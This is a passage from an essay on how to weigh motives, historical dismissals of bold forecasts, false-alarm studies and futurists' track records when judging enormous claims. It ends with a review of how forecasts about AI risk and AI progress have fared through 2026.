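Herd calls these numbers very rough, and the method has a particular problem with the choice of reading, because reading twice as many articles for one side doesn't necessarily double a person's odds. Suppose someone reads six articles for their own side and three against it. The three extra articles multiply the odds by about 3.4 if each article has a Bayes factor of 1.5, but by only about 1.16 if each has a Bayes factor of 1.05. The bias depends on how persuasive the articles are, which the reading studies don't measure.

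The calculation is still useful as a warning that small biases can add up, especially where nothing corrects them. It applies equally to people who believe an enormous conclusion and people who reject it, so it can explain why both groups are so confident, but it can't show which is right.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

We learn little just from finding that someone has a motive, because almost everyone has one. Suppose 90% of people who defend true claims and 95% of people who defend false ones have something to gain. Learning that a particular defender has something to gain then barely changes the odds that the claim is true, multiplying them by 90/95. The belief can also cause the motive. Someone who became convinced that AI was dangerous might well take a paid job trying to make it safer.

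Motivated people can also be right. In an experiment that Kunda describes, participants read about a witness who said that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Most people ignore how common green cabs are when they judge whether the witness was right. But when researchers asked participants to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they used this base rate, and estimated a much lower probability that the cab was green when green cabs were rare. They were right to use it. If 15% of cabs are green and the witness is right 80% of the time, the probability that the cab was green is only about 41%. A critic who cites the poor record of past prophecies may likewise want to dismiss a warning, but the listener still has to consider the record.

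A listener who can check an argument should therefore do so and largely ignore who made it. Motives matter more when the listener has to take someone's word for a fact, a judgement, or the claim that nobody has found a good objection. As with the self-interested lottery witness, it then helps to ask how often this person would say the same thing if it were false. The table applies this to a claim with a prior of 10%, using made-up rates for three people. The Bayes factor of an endorsement is the rate at which the person would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the rate if it were false.

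| Person | Endorses it if true | Endorses it if false | Credence if they endorse it | Credence if they reject it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral analyst | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Advocate with something to gain | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Critic with something to lose | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The advocate's support is weak evidence, with a Bayes factor of 1.9, but it still raises the credence. Support from someone who would endorse the claim whether or not it was true has a Bayes factor of 1, which leaves the credence at 10%. A motive makes an endorsement count *against* a claim only if the person is more likely to endorse the claim when it is false than when it is true.

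Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interests. If the advocate rejects the claim, credence in it falls to 1.1%, and if the critic accepts it, credence rises to 53%. MacAskill's 2020 essay is a mild example, because he wanted more action on extinction risk but still argued that we probably don't live at the hinge of history. The same applies to a critic in the AI industry who concedes that the danger is real, although an insider may also gain attention by saying so.

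The rates in the table are hard to know, but a listener can estimate them from what the person said about earlier claims and whether they ever conceded anything that hurt their cause. Several people who share an employer, funder or circle of friends shouldn't count as several independent witnesses. Agreement among those who have studied an argument closely is weaker evidence than it seems if most of the doubters stopped studying it early.

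### Whether to correct for motives in general

The experiments don't support a general correction in either direction. The best-known evidence that people deny frightening claims comes from small studies, and the larger climate studies found small effects or none. The evidence that severity raises estimates comes from simple tasks in which participants lost nothing by believing. Nobody has measured both pressures on the same people for a claim about the whole future, so we can't say that either is usually stronger.

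People can still allow for the possibility that their motives have biased them. Suppose someone has a credence of 10%, and thinks their motives are equally likely to have tripled their odds or cut them to a third. Without the bias, their credence would be about 4% or 25%, which average about 14%. For someone who starts at 90%, the same calculation gives about 86%. Uncertainty about the direction of a bias moves both people slightly towards the middle. Very small probabilities stay very small, since one in a million would rise only to about 1.7 in a million.

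## What became of enormous forecasts that were dismissed

Experiments can't show whether people usually believe enormous claims too readily or not readily enough, but we can also test this against history. Believers cite the experts who scoffed at aeroplanes and atomic energy, and doubters the prophets of famines and apocalypses that never came. Few of the famous dismissals rested on the size of the claim.

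### Newcomb and the flying machine

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, explained why he doubted that people would soon fly. Doubling a machine's length, width and height multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Newcomb therefore predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that inventors would need a new metal or a new force to lift a person. On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked in an article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) how an aeroplane that depended on its speed to stay up could stop without falling "a dead mass".

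Newcomb expected flight to have small consequences, so their size wasn't his reason for doubting it. He thought an aeroplane would carry only its owner and get from Boston to New York no faster or more cheaply than the train. He also expected the twentieth century to produce things "more surprising than the airship", along lines nobody could anticipate. Part of his doubt came from a base rate. Flight was a "wonder long sought and never found", and he compared it to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had pursued for thousands of years before they proved it impossible.

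His scaling argument is correct but incomplete, because lift also rises with the square of speed. A machine twice the size can fly if it goes about 41% faster, which takes roughly 41% more engine power for each kilogram of weight. The limit therefore depended on engines, and engines were improving. Newcomb also had evidence against his prediction about insects. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown steam-powered models weighing about 11 kilograms for more than half a mile. Langley announced in an essay reprinted by Library of America (2013) that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight".

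It was still reasonable to doubt that anyone could build a larger version, since Langley's own full-size machine fell into the Potomac two weeks before Newcomb's second article. Newcomb's certainty is harder to defend. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim to have demonstrated that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, but he had shown only that one way of scaling up a machine would fail.

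### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 physicists at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge split atoms with a beam of protons. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper that said the energy released "may transform civilisation" and that the electrical power available to mankind might multiply 160 times. But Rutherford told an audience in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming these atoms was "talking moonshine", according to a report in The Times reproduced by Today in Science History.

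As Backreaction (2011) points out, Rutherford was discussing the proton beam, and he was right about that. Most of the protons miss. If each hit released 160 times the energy of the proton that caused it, but only one proton in ten million hit anything, the machine would return less than 0.002% of the beam's energy.

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power had nothing to do with the amount of energy involved. He knew as well as anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

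The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee living in London, read about the speech and started looking for a way around the problem. The neutron, which physicists had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself, without a beam. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 without knowing which element would work. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, physicists found that uranium would, and the first atomic bombs exploded less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

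Rutherford was right that this machine would never be a power station, but anyone who took him to mean that nobody would ever get power from atoms was badly misled. Both he and Newcomb had good reasons to reject the known methods, but those reasons were weak evidence about methods that nobody had thought of yet.

### Bretz's flood

Size did count against J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago. In 1923 he proposed that an ice-age flood had carved the Channeled Scabland, a maze of dry canyons and abandoned waterfalls in the state of Washington. Nothing much depended on this claim about the distant past, but the flood he described was gigantic. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker 2008) reports that a colleague of Bretz's calculated a flow of about 160 cubic kilometres of water a day. At one narrow point the water would have stood more than 200 metres above the modern river.

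Bretz presented the idea to the Geological Society of Washington in January 1927, and five geologists answered him. W. C. Alden objected to the immense amount of water required and to the claim that all the channels had formed at about the same time. James Gilluly calculated that neither of the sources Bretz had suggested, a sudden warming or a volcano under the ice, could have supplied so much water. G. R. Mansfield doubted that floodwater could erode basalt so quickly. Oscar Meinzer thought that the Columbia River, swollen by ordinary meltwater, could have cut the channels over a longer period. E. T. McKnight disputed details of the southern channels.

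Some of Bretz's critics knew the area. McKnight (1927), in *The Spokane Flood*, argued from two summers of mapping there, and Meinzer had published a study of the groundwater in one of its valleys. Alden had not been there, and a popular version of the story says that none of the critics had. Glaciers.us says that only one of those whose replies appeared in print had been there. *Conclusion* (2023), an article in the *Pacific Northwesterner*, describes strong support for Bretz from local scientists, teachers and newspapers.

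Many geologists also had a general rule against explanations like his. They held that slow processes still at work today had shaped the landscape, and according to National Geographic (2017), a giant flood reminded them of the days when scholars used catastrophes to defend the biblical account of creation. That rule works much like a penalty on size, since it counts more heavily against larger floods.

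The missing source of water was a fair objection, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. The geologist Joseph Pardee had already described an ancient lake in Montana that held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water behind an ice dam, enough to sustain the calculated flow for about twelve days. He suggested the lake to Bretz as the source in 1925, and Bretz had accepted the idea by 1928, after some resistance. Most geologists remained unconvinced. In 1938 Richard Foster Flint was still attributing part of the scabland to "leisurely streams with normal discharge". Opinion began to change only in 1940, when Pardee described gravel ripples up to 15 metres high on the old lake bed, which showed that the lake had drained suddenly.

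By the 1960s the field evidence for Bretz's flood was overwhelming, and in 1979 he received the Geological Society of America's highest honour. Anyone who had deferred to the experts, as Scott Alexander came to do about Velikovsky, would have been wrong for decades. But evidence could settle this dispute. In 1925 Bretz had said that his hypothesis was wrong if the valleys downstream showed no sign of a flood, and he then went and looked. People who doubt a forecast about the coming century can't check it that way.

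### Famines and endless life

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill people that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted. According to a 2022 essay on failed predictions by the programmer Dan Luu, Ehrlich then changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in the book's opening, published an even more dire book in 1990, and later denied that he had ever made predictions.

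Ehrlich's book was a bestseller, and many people believed its enormous forecast. His best-known critic, the economist Julian Simon, thought that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find new supplies and substitutes. He didn't argue that such a disaster was too big to happen. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests in Asia when the book came out.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an equally enormous but happier forecast. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. From then on, the average person's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as they aged. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

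Luu checked Kurzweil's starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the increase was steady or slowing. For the forecast to come true, Kurzweil's figure had to double in ten years, but the actual American figure had to grow fivefold. A reader in 2001 could have found the mistake in a table of life expectancies without considering how strange it would be to live forever.

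### Why such lists prove little

Anyone can extend either list, but doing so would provide almost no evidence of how often enormous claims are true. People remember Newcomb's doubts about flight because the Wright brothers proved him wrong. In the same article, he mentions a party that the US Congress sent to Texas to make it rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Hardly anyone has heard of the scientists who correctly called the attempt absurd and were ridiculed for it by enthusiasts.

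Suppose people make 1,000 enormous claims, of which 10 are true, and a sceptic dismisses them all. The sceptic is right 99% of the time but misses all ten true claims, which are the ones that matter. A historian could later fill a book with the ten true claims that the sceptic rejected. The book would be the same if there had been 100,000 claims and ten true ones, because it leaves out the false claims, so readers can't use it to tell how often enormous claims are true. They couldn't tell from a book of ten ridiculous prophecies either, since a historian could write that book in both cases.

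The example also shows that the share of correct verdicts is a poor way to judge a sceptic. Suppose a second person briefly looks into each claim and pursues 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The last column of the table assumes a loss of 1 for each claim pursued and a gain of 50 for each true claim pursued.

| Policy | Correct verdicts | True claims pursued | False claims pursued | Net benefit |
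| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss everything | 990 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the promising claims | 899 | 8 | 99 | 293 |
| Pursue everything | 10 | 10 | 990 | −500 |

The second person makes ten times as many mistakes as the sceptic but does much better. This result depends on the second person being able to tell promising claims from the rest, and on the size of the benefit. If a true claim were worth less than about 13, the sceptic's policy would be best.

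### Counting false alarms

Getting beyond anecdotes requires collecting cases by a rule. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) did this for false alarms, to find out how often regulators who act on early warnings are acting against a danger that doesn't exist. Critics of precaution say this happens constantly.

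*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes how researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist.

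Only four of the 88 cases passed: the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of corn against a blight that never returned. The researchers judged the risk to be real in about a third of the cases and the evidence to be still unsettled in another third. The rest failed for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

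The 88 alarms were ones that critics had already singled out as false, not a sample of all alarms, so the figure of 4 in 88 can measure how careful the critics were but not how often warnings are wrong. The definition also excludes some plain errors, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which doesn't count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

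Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that it used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real". If all the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33, more than a third of the total.

An enormous forecast can also greatly overstate a danger that is real. The researchers classed acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, though it found no known harm to most forests. The study counts acid rain as a single case, so it doesn't separate the correct prediction that certain forests would be damaged from the incorrect one that forests everywhere would be destroyed.

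In a 2013 chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency series, Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. All the case studies in the first volume, from 2001, were warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they thought suitable. Neither volume can establish that false alarms are rarer, because the missed warnings come from a volume that contained only such cases. Together, the volumes do show that real dangers have often gone unaddressed for years after somebody pointed them out, and that critics have called many real or unsettled dangers hoaxes.

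The swine flu case also shows that acting on a false alarm can be sensible. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Assuming that vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, the programme was financially worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% for one like 1957's, or 3.5% for one like 1968's.

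The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One government adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The programme's weakness, even if the danger had been real, was that nobody had planned to reassess the threat before injecting millions of people.

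### Two reviews of past futurists

Regulators deal mostly with moderate-sized hazards. Two 2022 reviews of people who tried to foresee large changes in technology and society reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future if we don't select those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for entertaining people, and commissioned the firm Arb Research to find their predictions. In about eight weeks, the firm searched 475 files, covering roughly a third of their nonfiction, and graded the predictions it found as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). The table covers predictions that looked about 30 years ahead or more.

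| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if those count as misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The graders also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Of the predictions that departed furthest, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged the three mediocre but far from hopeless.

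Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. The others had made too few gradable predictions or had been too vague. For comparison, he chose people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. Luu admits that picking them from memory could bias the comparison. He thinks they did better because they knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

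The reviews disagree partly because Luu counts a near miss as a miss. But doing the same for the three writers would lower their scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points (see the last column of the table), far too little to close the gap. Luu also says he would have refused to grade many of the predictions that Arb marked right, such as statements that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would continue. Readers of Karnofsky's essay disputed particular grades too. The rest of the difference probably comes from the people chosen, since professional futurists have a reason to say startling things.

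Kurzweil's measured accuracy varies widely with the grader. He rated 86% of 147 predictions correct, including some that came true a year or two late. In Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), one group of graders rated 42% of his forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true, and a group of volunteers rated 30% that way. Luu's 7% is 4 correct predictions out of 59, from a different but overlapping list.

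Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in favor of his own views about this century whenever he has a choice. The accusation has some merit, but Luu's own choices tend to go the other way. In a follow-up study of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, Luu averages the grades for each prediction, and only 3 of 105 come out as "true". Only 32 (30%) come out as "false", although 52% of the individual grades were "false". Averaging moved most of the predictions into the middle, which makes Kurzweil look both right and wrong less often.

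### What a hit rate can show

Neither review has a baseline, and a hit rate is hard to interpret without one. Suppose a listener would give a certain kind of prediction a 5% chance before hearing who made it. If 40% of one forecaster's predictions of that kind come true, that forecaster's word has a Bayes factor of about 13. If only 7% come true, the Bayes factor is about 1.4, and a listener who had started at 7% would have no reason to change that estimate.

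Karnofsky argues that even forecasts of Heinlein's quality would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that this is the most important century. That holds if we use Heinlein's overall accuracy of 32%, but his accuracy on difficult predictions was 6%, and a claim about the most important century is surely difficult. An accuracy of 6% could still justify a small precaution, but not much confidence.

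A single hit rate also mixes small claims with enormous ones. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull, such as his forecast that people would widely use cochlear implants. Luu imagines someone who gets 7 of 40 boring predictions right and none of 22 wild ones. The overall hit rate is 11%, but it would be a mistake to give the next wild prediction an 11% chance. Similarly, Asimov's success with telephones and Mars probes is only weak evidence about how well anyone can foresee the transformation of civilisation.

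Forecasters can also be far too confident and still be useful. Karnofsky cites a 2002 study that found about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence and called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but argues that they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. On Muehlhauser's reading, a listener who had cut Kahn and Wiener's confidence in half would have been about right. But the listener would have needed to know the correct discount in advance, and for Kurzweil or Kaku it would probably have been much larger.

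### The missing dataset

To test whether a claim's size is itself a reason for doubt, researchers would need a collection of claims recorded before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would have to include the forgotten ones, with their exact wording, dates and the evidence available at the time. Judges who didn't know the outcomes would rate how enormous each claim was. The collection would also need modest claims from the same fields, covering similar periods and resting on similar evidence. If the enormous claims came true less often than modest ones with equally good evidence, their size would be a reason to lower our confidence in them. If they came true just as often, doubters could judge them by their evidence alone.

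The collection would have to be large. Suppose 1% of enormous claims and 3% of comparable modest ones come true. With 100 of each, researchers should expect one success against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so they might need 1,000 of each, where the expected difference of 10 against 30 would be hard to attribute to chance. They would also need to record who dismissed each claim, why, and how confidently, because a critic who gives a claim a 5% chance isn't necessarily mistaken if it comes true.

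Even this collection would have two gaps. It could never include a correct prediction of human extinction. And many of the largest claims, such as the physicist Gerard O'Neill's forecasts for 2081, can't be graded yet, so the claims that can be graded are mostly those that predicted quick results. People who expect a transformation within ten years may be worse forecasters than people who expect it within a hundred, and their failures would then make the slower forecasts look worse than they are.

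## How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasts about AI are the closest thing to the missing collection. Since 2022, people who expect enormous changes and people who doubt them have given probabilities for the same questions, and some of the answers are now known. But AI is only one case, and it attracted forecasters partly because it was already improving quickly.

Sceptics often point out that many AI researchers expected far too much between 1956 and 1973, and some people say that transformative AI has been "just around the corner" ever since. Karnofsky thinks the second claim is wrong. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. The excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. He therefore counts only one period of excessive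 hopes for human-level AI, and sees little reason for it to place a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today.

One failure still matters because the forecasters were experts in the field. Karnofsky relied on a historical review by a colleague, who couldn't be sure he would have seen through the optimism at the time.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. At least 88 were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including about 30 on AI. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and written reasons as they worked in teams. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts reaching as far as 2100 could not be checked in time to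 award prizes, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

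In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

There are reasons to be wary of both groups. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. That community takes extinction risk unusually seriously, so Trammell's worry about who stays to hear an argument applies here. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but superforecasters are a small group who often discuss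 forecasts with one another, which may have helped them make those predictions.

The smallest estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the Institute's staff expected a much weaker effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

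Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters thought the problem deserved more work even though they considered disaster unlikely.

### The first scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

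| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad academic exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a Bayes factor of about 65. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The olympiad result alone gives a factor of less than 4.

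The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the questions whose answers are known, the two groups were about equally accurate.

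Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but didn't beat the trend method.

The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends over a short period, so their success is not a good reason to doubt every dramatic forecast. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecast that it won't happen has a 96% chance of being right over two years, but only about a 21% chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

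### Multiplying ten steps

A very low forecast can also come from breaking an outcome into parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the estimates. Sanders had experience in both AI and forecasting, as an OpenAI employee who had won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament.

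| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
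| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The product of ten probabilities will nearly always be small, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. This was also part of Harms's complaint about the five-stage estimate of AI disaster. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Moving each of the ten figures halfway to 100% raises the product from 0.4% to about 12%.

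The more technical objection is that the steps may depend on one another. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance of success when considered separately. If they are independent, all ten succeed about 0.6% of the time. But suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each step has a 95% chance, or a hard one, where each has a 25% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed about 30% of the time. Once the first few have succeeded, the problem is probably easy, and a careful estimator should give each later step about a 95% chance. People who consider the steps one at a time can easily forget to make this adjustment.

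Another possible mistake is leaving out alternative routes. If a step can succeed in either of two independent ways, each with a 40% chance, it has a 64% chance of succeeding.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They kept the steps general enough to cover many routes, and they adjusted for earlier successes. Some adjustments lowered the result, because they thought governments would be more likely to regulate, and rival countries more likely to go to war, if AGI were close. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough to justify their extreme confidence.

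Events up to December 2026 have tested only part of the chain. Software has progressed faster than most people expected, but setting both software steps to 100% would raise the product only to about 1.7%. Setting the cost step to 100% as well would raise it to about 10%. The cost estimate relies on a comparison with the human brain and on the limits of chip design. Recent successes in mathematics and coding don't directly test either of these, and they provide little evidence about robots.

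Nothing has derailed AI progress so far, but that is weak evidence against the paper. Its five estimates of derailment risk together imply a 38% chance of reaching 2043 without a derailment. If that risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of no derailment by now would have been about 84%.

The result is also narrower than it may seem. Under this definition, automating all driving would not count as transformative AGI. The 0.4% figure is also not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI able to design a devastating weapon would need to do so only once, so its hourly cost would hardly matter.

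### AI in late 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some stake in the result, but many of the forecasts were numerical and he reports his own mistakes.

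In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

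The biggest surprise was in original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040 and, according to Bazir, a 20% chance by 2030. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

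The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* says that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professionals finished ahead of a team of ten AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

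Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes a Stanford study's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way".

Sales of AI have nevertheless grown faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. That is only about 0.1% of the world economy, so AI companies can beat revenue forecasts without visibly changing national productivity.

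These mistakes are hard to blame on the size of the conclusion, because a computer scoring 94% instead of 32% on a test does not in itself change anyone's life. Some forecasters may have resisted high scores because of what they seemed to imply, but Todd has a simpler explanation for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to fall partway back to the older trend. He also misread the scores, since going from 2% to 4% can be as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

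### Two rival pictures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of enormous change from AI. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Scott Alexander, who recommended learned helplessness to most people, co-wrote it. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought it more likely than not that AGI would come later.

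*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. On one coding test, for example, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%.

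By November they thought one crucial part of the scenario, AI speeding up AI progress, was ahead of schedule. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

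These scores deserve some caution because the forecasters graded themselves. The November change also relied heavily on one rough estimate for one company, for which METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace was plausible. The predicted dates for the most consequential parts of the scenario haven't arrived yet.

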